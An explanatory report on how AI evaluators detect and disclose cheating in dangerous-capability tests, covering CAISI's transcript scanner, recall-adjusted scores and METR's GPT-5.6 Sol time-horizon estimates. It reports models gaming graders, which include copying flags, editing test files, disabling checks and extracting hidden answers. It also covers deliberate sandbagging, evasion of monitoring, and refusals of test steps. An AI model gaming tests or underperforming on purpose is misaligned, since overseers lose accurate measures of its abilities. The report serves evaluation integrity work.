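# Disclosing how dangerous capability results were checked for cheating

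## What a dangerous capability score is and how it can be wrong

AI developers test their models for capabilities that could cause severe harm, chiefly assisting with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and automating AI research. Specialist companies, nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also run these tests. A dangerous capability result is a published score or finding from one of them. Developers use these results to help decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

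A model can earn a high score without having the ability being tested, for example by finding the answer on a website or by satisfying the marking program without doing the task. Evaluators can often detect this by reading the record of the run, and can then correct the score. People who see only the published score cannot. This is the case for requiring publishers to say how they checked the records, and much of the difficulty is deciding how much they should have to say.

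### One task, from instructions to score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional "capture the flag" hacking competitions, in which competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

In one task, the model must get past a login page that requires several one-time passwords. The instructions name the server and list the files provided, which are a copy of the server's source code with a dummy flag in place of the real one. The designers' solution is to find some exposed login details and a bug in the password check by reading that code, then combine the two in an attack.

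The model works as an agent, meaning it acts through software tools in a loop instead of answering once. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and a command, and the test environment runs the command and returns the output. When the model submits an answer, a short program compares it with the flag and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The program also returns 1 if the flag appears in the output of the model's commands, regardless of how it got there.

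The rest is in the transcript, which evaluators also call a log or trajectory. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) says a transcript can include the instructions, the model's responses and reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and details such as timestamps and error codes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends also including the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading is itself a source of error. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early exercise in which agents built on nine models worked through 71 cyber tasks and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

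Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on a variant of the password task that asks intermediate questions. The model failed the question about which file contained the bug, but it answered the others correctly and produced the flag. Based on the flag alone, it scores 1. That score doesn't show that the model failed a question, nor would it show whether a model had copied the flag from a past competitor's blog.

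### Illegitimate success and its neighbours

An illegitimate success is a run that scores as a success although the model did not show the capability the evaluator meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, who searched CAISI's test records in 2025, divide these cases into two types.

In solution contamination, the model gets the answer during the test from a source it should not have had. Internet access is a common cause because many competition tasks have walkthroughs online, but the leak can also come from the test environment itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a leak in a biology test where the model had to pick the protein designs that would bind to a target. The testers withheld the number of correct answers, but when they read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had inferred it from a variable name in the test environment.

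Grader gaming, a form of reward hacking, means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. A scorer that checks for a secret flag is fairly hard to cheat, but others are easier. In CAISI's records, several models were supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw but overloaded it instead. The scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

Cheating is the wider term. It covers any attempt, successful or not, to reach the goal by a route that the task forbids or that its designers did not mean to permit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the term without implying an intent to deceive. CAISI's *Background* to its search goes further and disregards what the model understood, because only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. A model can therefore score an illegitimate success without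 breaking any stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI's own Cybench instructions had not told models to avoid online walkthroughs.

Failed attempts to cheat don't change the score. CAISI found that every model it checked on Cybench had tried to guess a flag at least once, but none ever succeeded. AISI's published cheating rates count attempts, so they are of little use for estimating how much of a score is false. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to first work out how often the behaviour occurs in successful runs and in failed ones.

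Test questions in the training data are a separate problem, because the leak happens before the test begins. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it remembered. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated and built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this kind of leak, and a transcript is weaker evidence of it because a remembered answer can look much like a reasoned one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "contamination" for both problems, so a developer who reports having checked for contamination may have checked for either.

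The hardest cases are legitimate solutions that nobody expected. ExploitGym, another test in the Astra system card, counts a success only if the model retrieves the flag and a second model confirms that the attack used the intended flaw. An attack through a different real flaw in the same software scores nothing. Yet when Astra used two previously unknown flaws in the newer version of ExploitBench, OpenAI presented this as a sign of the model's capability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network whose designers had planted no way in, so any path a model finds there is its own discovery and can't be compared with an intended route.

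Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict what a model will do elsewhere, so they would not count every such case on the principle that "a win is a win", as some people would. They ask whether the success would survive a small change in the environment, which is a good enough way to sort most cases. An attacker could use a newly discovered flaw in real software, but a walkthrough of an old competition would not help against a target that nobody has written up. Rules can also be too strict. CAISI used to forbid models to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, but relaxed the rule because human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it.

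### Scores that come out too low

A score can also be too low, because a model that doesn't finish a task may still have the skill to do it. Dubois and colleagues ran Cybench and got unexpectedly low scores. In the transcripts, they found models refusing key steps as too dangerous or stopping halfway. A keyword search caught only some of these refusals, because models word them in many ways. In AISI's exercise with 6,390 transcripts, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%.

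Evaluators can adjust for refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, gave Astra 57.8% on one of its benchmarks after leaving out the questions the model refused. The adjustment works well if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. If the model refuses the most hazardous questions and those are also the hardest, the adjusted score will be too high.

Broken tasks also lower scores. OpenAI found that one of its older tests of AI research ability contained questions that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test of airline customer service. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that models solved on all five tries from 20.8% to 40.0%. This test does not measure a dangerous capability, but it shows how much broken tasks can lower a score that nobody has checked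 for them.

A weak test set-up has the same effect. The software around the model, which evaluators call a harness or scaffold, determines which tools it has, how much it remembers and how long it may work. OpenAI's playbook cites an AISI cyber test in which raising the token limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59% (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested, so the score was a lower bound on capability.

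Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Transcripts may not always reveal sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

In an integrity check, also called integrity auditing, people, software or both examine transcripts for illegitimate successes. The software is often a scanner, which is a language model or program that reads transcripts and flags suspected cheating for a person to review. A scanner's recall is the share of real cases it catches. An audit, by contrast, is an outside examination of whether a developer keeps its commitments or the law. An integrity check can only remove successes, so a score may still be far too low after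 one. An evaluator who removes illegitimate successes but ignores refusals has corrected the score only downward, which is the less cautious direction if the worry is that a dangerous model will pass as a safe one.

### Where results appear and what they feed

Most results reach the public in a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Some companies call theirs a model card or model report. Outside evaluators' results often appear there first, summarized by the developer, and the evaluators may also publish their own accounts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is one example. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio's public post followed on December 2. Government institutes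 also publish separately, and AISI's report on the same model came out on December 1.

The scores matter because they help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the risks must be sufficiently reduced even while it is still in development. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of its tests by the threshold they help assess.

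Some tests also have an indicative threshold, a score that would suggest the model is approaching the level in question. OpenAI set the threshold for the protein test with the revealing variable name at 30%, based on a survey of 20 experts and the judgment of its own specialists. Astra scored zero, and OpenAI retired the test, partly because of that leak.

A dangerous capability score is only part of the evidence about how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity based on benchmarks and expert-led tests. In the expert-led tests, Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, weighs evidence of uneven quality, and how much an unchecked score can affect its judgment depends on what other evidence it has.

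### Five levels of integrity disclosure

An integrity disclosure is a published statement of how the evaluator carried out the integrity check, what they found and how the score changed. Publishers differ widely in how much they disclose, so a scale is useful for comparing them.

| Level | What the publisher provides | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silence | Nothing on whether anyone examined the transcripts | Nothing: a checked score and an unchecked one look the same |
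| 2. Bare assurance | A statement that someone looked and the results are sound | Accept it or not, depending on trust in the publisher |
| 3. Method | Who or what read the transcripts, how many, what they looked for and how people confirmed the flagged cases | Judge whether the check could have caught the likely kinds of cheating |
| 4. Findings | The number of illegitimate successes, the check's error rates, and the score before and after correction | See how far the result depends on the evaluator's decisions |
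| 5. Access | The transcripts themselves, for the public or for vetted outsiders | Repeat the check |

AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. This statement is close to the second level. AISI mentions manual review of transcripts but does not say how many transcripts people read or how much cheating they might have missed. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* belongs at the third level. Three models read each transcript alongside a list of known cheating risks, the original score and the intended solution, and each rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of 5 or more, and people confirmed the cases of successful cheating.

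OpenAI's playbook offers a partial example of the fourth level. The evaluation organisation METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability, at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking. The estimates before and after disqualification are the most useful part of such a disclosure, but it should also include the check's recall, the share of cheating cases it catches. "We found no cheating" is much stronger evidence if the check catches nineteen cases in twenty than if it catches half. Without the recall figure, a reader learns roughly what a second-level disclosure would tell them.

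Full access to transcripts has already been useful for ordinary coding tests. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, host the transcripts behind its leaderboard. When users discovered that models could look up later versions of the code, outsiders could work out which scores this had affected. Where trade secrets or privacy prevent full access, Kirgis and colleagues suggest redaction and access restricted to independent evaluators. In dangerous capability tests, the transcript of a successful run may also contain working instructions for an attack.

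## The US government institute's search of its own test records

CAISI is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It tests commercial models for risks to national security, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre took in 2026. By 2025 the centre had run too many tests on too many models for its staff to read every transcript. Hamin and Edelman built a scanner, ran it on the centre's existing transcripts, and published their findings that November.

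The scanner's three reviewer models used a separate rubric for each benchmark. According to CAISI, each rubric gave examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, and had an "other" category for anything new. A reviewer model returned a confidence rating, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person could go straight to the passage. It could also mark cases where cheating had led directly to the successful solution. This mark matters most for the score because it separates illegitimate successes from attempts that failed.

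### What the scanner found

The published counts cover three benchmarks. Cybench and CVE-Bench test hacking ability. In CVE-Bench, the model must exploit a known flaw in a target server's software and cause a particular effect there, such as creating a file. SWE-bench Verified tests bug fixing, which is not a dangerous capability, but models can cheat on it in much the same ways.

| Benchmark | Route to the illegitimate success | Cases found | What the search covered | Share of all transcripts |
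|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 40 tasks; attempts per task varied by model | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 498 tasks, one attempt per model | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: 5 | 498 tasks, one attempt per model | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Causing the required effect without using the intended flaw | At least five models | 15 tasks; attempts per task varied by model | 4.8% |

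The percentages are small partly because they seem to pool all the models. Five models attempted each of the 498 SWE-bench tasks once, producing 2,490 transcripts. The five cases from o4-mini are 0.2% of that total but 1% of o4-mini's own transcripts. A decision about releasing a model depends on that model's score, so the pooled figure is the wrong one to use.

A reader can't do the same calculation for GPT-5 on Cybench, because CAISI gives the number of tasks but not the number of attempts. Three copied flags would have added 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score if it tried each task once, but only 1.5 points if it tried each task five times.

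An ordinary test setting made cheating possible in some of the SWE-bench cases. CAISI had left internet access on so that models could install the software they needed. OpenAI's o3 used it to download the latest version of the program it was supposed to repair, in which somebody had already fixed the bug. The benchmark's documentation did not specify whether to allow internet access, but CAISI found from transcripts posted online by other evaluators that they had been running the benchmark without it. The cases involving o4-mini did not require internet access. In one, a check in the code was failing because some entries overlapped. The instructions suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check instead.

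CVE-Bench had by far the highest cheating rate, largely because a few of its tasks had loopholes that several models found independently. The test has only 15 tasks, so exploiting a loophole in one can raise a model's score by almost 7 percentage points. The benchmark's designers have since closed some of these loopholes in an updated version.

CAISI calls all of these shares lower bounds. The scanner may have missed some cases, but false alarms should be rare because people confirmed every successful case in the table. CAISI also mentions that models found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had left within their reach, but gives no count for that leak. Cheating can have much larger effects in other evaluations. CAISI cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many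 benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

### Why most attempts failed

Models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, some models guessed at the flag in most of their attempts, usually by combining words from the task description. On both hacking benchmarks, models edited their own copy of the target's source code to remove its protections. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the test files at least once, for instance to change the expected output or skip a failing test.

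None of this worked, because the test set-up happened to block it. A guessed flag has to match the real one exactly. The real target runs on a separate server, so changes to the local copy don't affect it. SWE-bench restores the original test files before grading. Online walkthroughs and crashed servers did produce successes, because the set-up didn't block them. Sometimes luck determined whether an attempt succeeded. Anthropic's Opus 4 looked through later changes in a project's history, as other SWE-bench users had seen models do, but CAISI found no case in which it reached the official fix for the bug it was working on.

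A low rate of illegitimate success therefore partly reflects the test set-up. If another evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks but forgets to restore the test files, the failed attempts to cheat could succeed. This is a reason to record failed attempts even though they don't change the score, but an evaluator who only wants to correct a score can save a lot of work by reading just the successful runs.

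### How to carry out an integrity check

CAISI turned its experience into a set of recommended practices. According to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI then contributed several of them to the "seven steps" paper by Dubois and colleagues, whose authors come from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations. The paper's steps also apply to cheating, but its worked example is a scanner for refusals, so its accuracy figures do not.

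An evaluator first decides what question the check should answer. "Can we trust this result?" is too vague for a scanner, so the evaluator needs a more specific question, such as "In how many successful runs did the model cause the effect without exploiting the intended flaw?" The evaluator also needs to know which tools the model had, whether it could use the internet, what the instructions permitted and how the scoring worked, because the same action, such as downloading a program's source code, can be normal research in one test and cheating in another.

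Next, the evaluator assembles the transcripts and attaches the original score and the intended solution to each. At this stage, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs and made sure that every model had the same number of runs on each test. Removing runs is sensible when looking for refusals, but it could remove evidence of cheating, because a run may have ended early when the model crashed something. An evaluator who drops runs should at least report how many.

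Someone then reads a sample of transcripts before building anything. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, tasks where repeated attempts got very different scores, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. These are good places to find shortcuts, and they give the evaluator real examples for the rubric.

CAISI found it useful to start with an "overzealous" rubric, which might flag every internet search or every success that differed from the intended solution. People then reviewed the flags and narrowed the rules. Starting broad makes sense because a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a kind of cheating that the scanner never flags may stay hidden. False alarms also fell when CAISI gave the scanner the clearer task rules it had written for the models.

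Some scanners start solving the task instead of grading it, and some report things that aren't in the transcript. Scanners can also miss evidence in the middle of a long transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts into pieces and requiring the scanner to cite the passage behind each flag.

Using several reviewer models reduces the effect of one model's random mistakes, and disagreements between them show where the rubric is unclear. It helps less with mistakes the reviewers share. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, which is a concern when the scanner and the tested model come from the same developer. Averaging can also hide a correct detection. CAISI reported only cases that averaged at least 5 out of 10 across its three reviewers, and it does not explain how it counts a reviewer that flags nothing.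 If that counts as zero, a case that only one reviewer spots can average no more than 3.3 and would not be reported.

CAISI's reviewer models had trouble telling whether a run had succeeded. They also mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts, particularly in hacking competitions, where organisers hide flags in many different places. The reviewers became significantly more reliable once they could see the official solution write-ups. However, a file of solutions in a convenient format would also make cheating easier for a model that found it, so CAISI suggests that benchmark designers might release such files only on request.

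People then label a set of transcripts to check the scanner against. Where the judgement is subjective, as it often is when deciding whether an unexpected solution is legitimate, Dubois and colleagues want several raters, ideally ones who haven't seen the scanner's verdict. The labels should cover transcripts the scanner passed as clean as well as those it flagged, so that the evaluator can estimate how many cases it missed as well as how many of its flags were right. CAISI stores its labels so that it can test later versions of the scanner against them.

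The final test of a scanner should use transcripts that weren't used to design it. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for their refusal scanner, where F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and 1 is perfect. They then changed the definition of one kind of refusal to fix errors they had noticed and compared the scanner with their validation set again, so the set no longer tested it on unseen cases. An evaluator who wants a dependable recall figure has to keep some labelled transcripts back until the rubric is final, and test again after switching to a different scanner model. Disguised cheating is also likely to be harder to recognise than refusal. Dubois and colleagues note that current scanners detect explicit signs of reward hacking well, but that subtler signs are harder to detect.

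If cheating was rare, CAISI suggests finding the affected runs by hand and discarding them. If it affected many tasks, the evaluator can add a second model to the scoring to automatically fail any run that broke the rules. In its new instructions for CVE-Bench, CAISI warns models that crashing the server without exploiting the specified flaw will count as a failure.

The evaluator can also fix the test. CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline, but to allow software installation and access to a list of approved websites in its cyber tests. Models had legitimate reasons to go online in those tests, such as reading documentation, and cutting them off completely could make the scores too low.

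### How recall changes the score

Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at a set of hacking tasks and the scoring program counts 80 as successes, a score of 40%. A scanner flags some of the successful transcripts, and people review them and confirm that 12 of the successes were illegitimate. If the evaluator counts those 12 as failures, the score falls to 68 out of 200, or 34%.

Subtracting the confirmed cases from the successes gives the right score only if the check caught every case of cheating. If its recall is 80%, the 12 confirmed cases imply a real total of about 15. The best estimate of the score is then 65 out of 200, or 32.5%. In general, the evaluator divides the confirmed cases by the recall, subtracts the result from the successes, and divides the remainder by the number of runs.

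| Recall of the check | Illegitimate successes expected | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 34% |
| 80% | 15 | 32.5% |
| 60% | 20 | 30% |
| 40% | 30 | 25% |

The statement "we found and removed 12 illegitimate successes" fits all four rows.

The success rate also depends on how the evaluator treats the 12 runs. Counting them as failures gives 34%, while discarding them leaves 68 successes in 188 runs, or 36%. The first method assumes that the model would never have succeeded on those runs without cheating, and the second assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did on the others. Repeating the runs with the loophole closed avoids both assumptions and is the better choice when feasible.

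To estimate recall, an evaluator has to check successes the scanner didn't flag. Suppose the scanner flagged 20 of the 80 successes, including the 12 confirmed cases. The evaluator closely reads a random 20 of the 60 unflagged successes and finds one more that is illegitimate. That suggests about three among the 60, for a total of 15. Recall could then be estimated as 12 out of 15, or 80%.

The estimate is uncertain, however, because it rests on a single case. One bad transcript in a sample of 20 is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 12 among the 60, which would make the true score 28%. Cheating is often rare, so this problem is hard to avoid. Dubois and colleagues suggest running the scanner on a larger collection of transcripts to find more real cases, or creating artificial ones. Artificial cases are useful only if they are as hard to spot as real ones, so a recall figure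 should come with a description of the cases used to calculate it.

Some evaluators may have no scanner and just read a few transcripts. Suppose an evaluator reads 20 randomly chosen successes and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all successes were illegitimate, the chance of drawing 20 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of the successes are illegitimate, but can't rule out 10%. If there are only 80 successes, the limit is slightly lower, at nine of the 80, because the sample is a quarter of the whole. Lowering the limit to 1% in a large collection would take about 300 clean transcripts.

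A small sample of transcripts can easily miss cheating at the rates CAISI found. At the Cybench rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 20 transcripts would include at least one case only about 6% of the time. Even at the CVE-Bench rate of 4.8%, it would include none more than a third of the time. These calculations assume that the reader recognises every case, which is optimistic for long transcripts, and a model's written reasoning may not mention the shortcut it took.

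To judge a corrected score, a reader needs to know how many runs and scored successes each model had, how many transcripts the evaluator checked and how it chose them, how many successes it confirmed as illegitimate, and what it did with those runs. The reader also needs the recall of the whole check, and the number and kind of test cases used to measure it. The number of raw flags is much less useful because it depends mainly on how readily the scanner flags transcripts. The necessary information fits in a short table without revealing how to carry out an attack. CAISI's write-up includes much of it but has no recall figure, and it doesn't give the number of attempts by each model for the two hacking benchmarks.

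### CAISI's later evaluation reports

CAISI (2025) encouraged other evaluators to look for cheating, share what they find, and describe their review methods when they report results from tests of agents. Where secrecy or a private benchmark prevents the release of transcripts, it proposed publishing either the test configuration and review method or transcripts for a representative part of the test. These recommendations are voluntary, as is NIST's draft guidance on evaluations, AI 800-2.

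CAISI has not visibly followed its own advice. Between December 2025 and July 2026 it published four evaluations with hacking scores, one of them jointly with AISI, and in none of them did it say whether anyone had checked the transcripts for cheating. CAISI may well have run its scanner each time, but readers can't tell, so these reports fall under silence, the first level of disclosure.

The earliest came out on December 12, 2025, two weeks after the cheating write-up. In it, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with several others on the same three benchmarks that Hamin and Edelman had searched. CAISI reported a Cybench score of 73.5% for GPT-5 but didn't say whether that included the flags GPT-5 had copied from the internet. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. Opus 4 was one of the models that had got around the intended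 flaws on that benchmark, so removing illegitimate successes could plausibly reverse the order. CAISI referred readers to a September 2025 report for its methods, which came out before CAISI had published anything on cheating.

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and took other precautions. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them by their results, and it used two that were not public. Private tests protect well against answers that models find online or remember from training, but not against a badly designed scoring program. The hacking test was not one of the two private tests, and drew its challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University.

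The most detailed of the four reports is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its 21 pages cover the harness, the token budgets, the active safeguards and the numerical precision at which CAISI ran the model, but don't mention a transcript check. The report also combines results from many benchmarks into a single measure of ability, and the hacking version of that measure still uses old Cybench and CVE-Bench results. CAISI does not say whether it first removed the successes it knew were illegitimate.

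On that combined scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If all the tasks were equally hard, correcting the worked example's score from 40% to 32.5% would lower the model's rating by about 57 points, and correcting it to 25% would lower the rating by about 120. CAISI's stated uncertainty for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 28 points either way. Results from other benchmarks would reduce the effect, but it could still exceed the published margin of error, which reflects only statistical uncertainty.

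A check would have been easiest for Kimi K3, which UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessed in July. The model attacked a simulated company network ten times and completed the whole 32-step attack once. The two institutes concluded that it can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. That conclusion depends heavily on the one successful run. If that run was illegitimate, the completion rate is zero, and a person could have found out by reading a single transcript. The institutes report the number of attempts, the token limit and several ways in which the network was easier to attack than a real one, but they don't say whether anybody read the transcript of the successful run.

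The same assessment tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the browser-engine benchmark on which CAISI had also tested GLM-5.2. Z.ai disclosed slightly more about its own use of that benchmark. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company let the model reach only essential websites, to stop it from cheating. This closed one obvious route but does not show that anyone examined the transcripts afterwards. Cheating is a real concern for this model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the evaluation company Irregular had caught it breaking instructions in tests of its hacking ability.

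CAISI may now have less capacity to set an example. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. The story overstates the case when it says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance from the centre on measuring how much AI systems help the people who use them, which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

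## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol: three scores from one set of runs

The nonprofit METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, partly by measuring how much programming and research the agents could do without people. In its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave three estimates of the model's ability from a single set of runs, ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270. The estimates differed only in how METR scored the runs in which it had caught the model cheating.

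### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a human expert needs. It does not measure how long the model can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

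The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as its length. The model makes six independent attempts at each task, within a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives a probability of success for any task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

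If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the horizon, the curve is:

log-odds of success = *b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when the two chances are equal, which happens when *t* equals *h*. The slope *b* is how much the log-odds falls each time the task length doubles.

This formula assumes that tasks get steadily harder for a model as the logarithm of the time humans need rises. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. It held fairly well except for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones. That exception matters little for a model whose horizon is many hours.

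The shortage of long tasks matters more. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original test suite, counted only six tasks that take people two to four hours, most of them from hacking contests. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to reward-hack. Even so, METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

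### Three treatments of the cheating runs

For this suite, METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

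| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done about as well as in its other runs on tasks of that length |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | The shortcut demonstrates the ability the task was meant to measure |

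For someone working a 40-hour week, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, 71 hours is nearly two weeks and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. The top of the interval for the 71-hour score is more than five years. METR does not consider any of the three scores a robust measurement. Only the lowest is under the 16-hour limit, and its interval extends well past that limit.

The treatment of cheating also changes how Sol ranks against its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Either of the other treatments would put Sol ahead of that estimate.

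Counting the cheating runs as successes is the hardest choice to defend, because a real project has no expected answer to copy. Hiding an exploit in a submission takes some hacking skill, but a software-writing task isn't meant to measure that.

Counting the runs where Sol cheated as failures can make its time horizon too low, since Sol may have been able to do some of those tasks properly and taken the shortcut because it was easier.

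Dropping the runs with cheating introduces its own bias. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are mostly the ones that were going well, and the horizon comes out too high. Dropping runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. If METR made its usual six attempts at each, Sol must have cheated in all six.

Closing the loopholes and repeating Sol's runs would avoid these assumptions, but METR does not report doing so. A full evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and repairing a task takes further work. Repeating some tasks with stricter instructions would take less work and might reduce cheating, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

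### Why a few runs matter so much

Suppose a model makes ten attempts each at 1-hour, 8-hour and 64-hour tasks. It cheats in three of the 8-hour attempts and five of the 64-hour attempts, and the scoring program counts all eight as successes. The evaluator detects all eight and has the same three options as METR.

| Treatment of the eight cheating runs | Success at 1 hour | Success at 8 hours | Success at 64 hours | Horizon |
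|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 90% | 50% | 10% | 8 hours |
| Drop | 90% | 71% | 20% | About 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 90% | 80% | 60% | About 175 hours |

To find the horizon, the evaluator converts each success rate to log-odds and fits a straight line against the number of doublings in task length. With the cheating runs counted as failures, the log-odds are 2.2, 0 and −2.2. They fall by 0.73 per doubling and reach zero at 8 hours. With those runs counted as successes, the log-odds are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, which fall by only 0.30 per doubling. That line is still above zero at 64 hours, so the evaluator has to extend it to get a horizon of 175 hours, nearly three times the length of the longest task anyone ran.

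The flatter line is also more sensitive to any other error. If every success rate is too high by 0.3 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 57%, the horizon lengthens by a third on the steeper line but doubles on the flatter one.

Dropping runs can cause a similar problem. If the model had cheated in all ten 64-hour attempts, dropping them would leave only the 1-hour and 8-hour tasks. The line through those two points crosses zero at about 35 hours, more than four times the length of the longest remaining task. METR was in much the same position with its 71-hour estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

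In METR's real suite, a single faulty task can affect several runs because success tends to cluster by task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, for example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A loophole can turn six failures on a task into six successes, which is about 3% of all runs on the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

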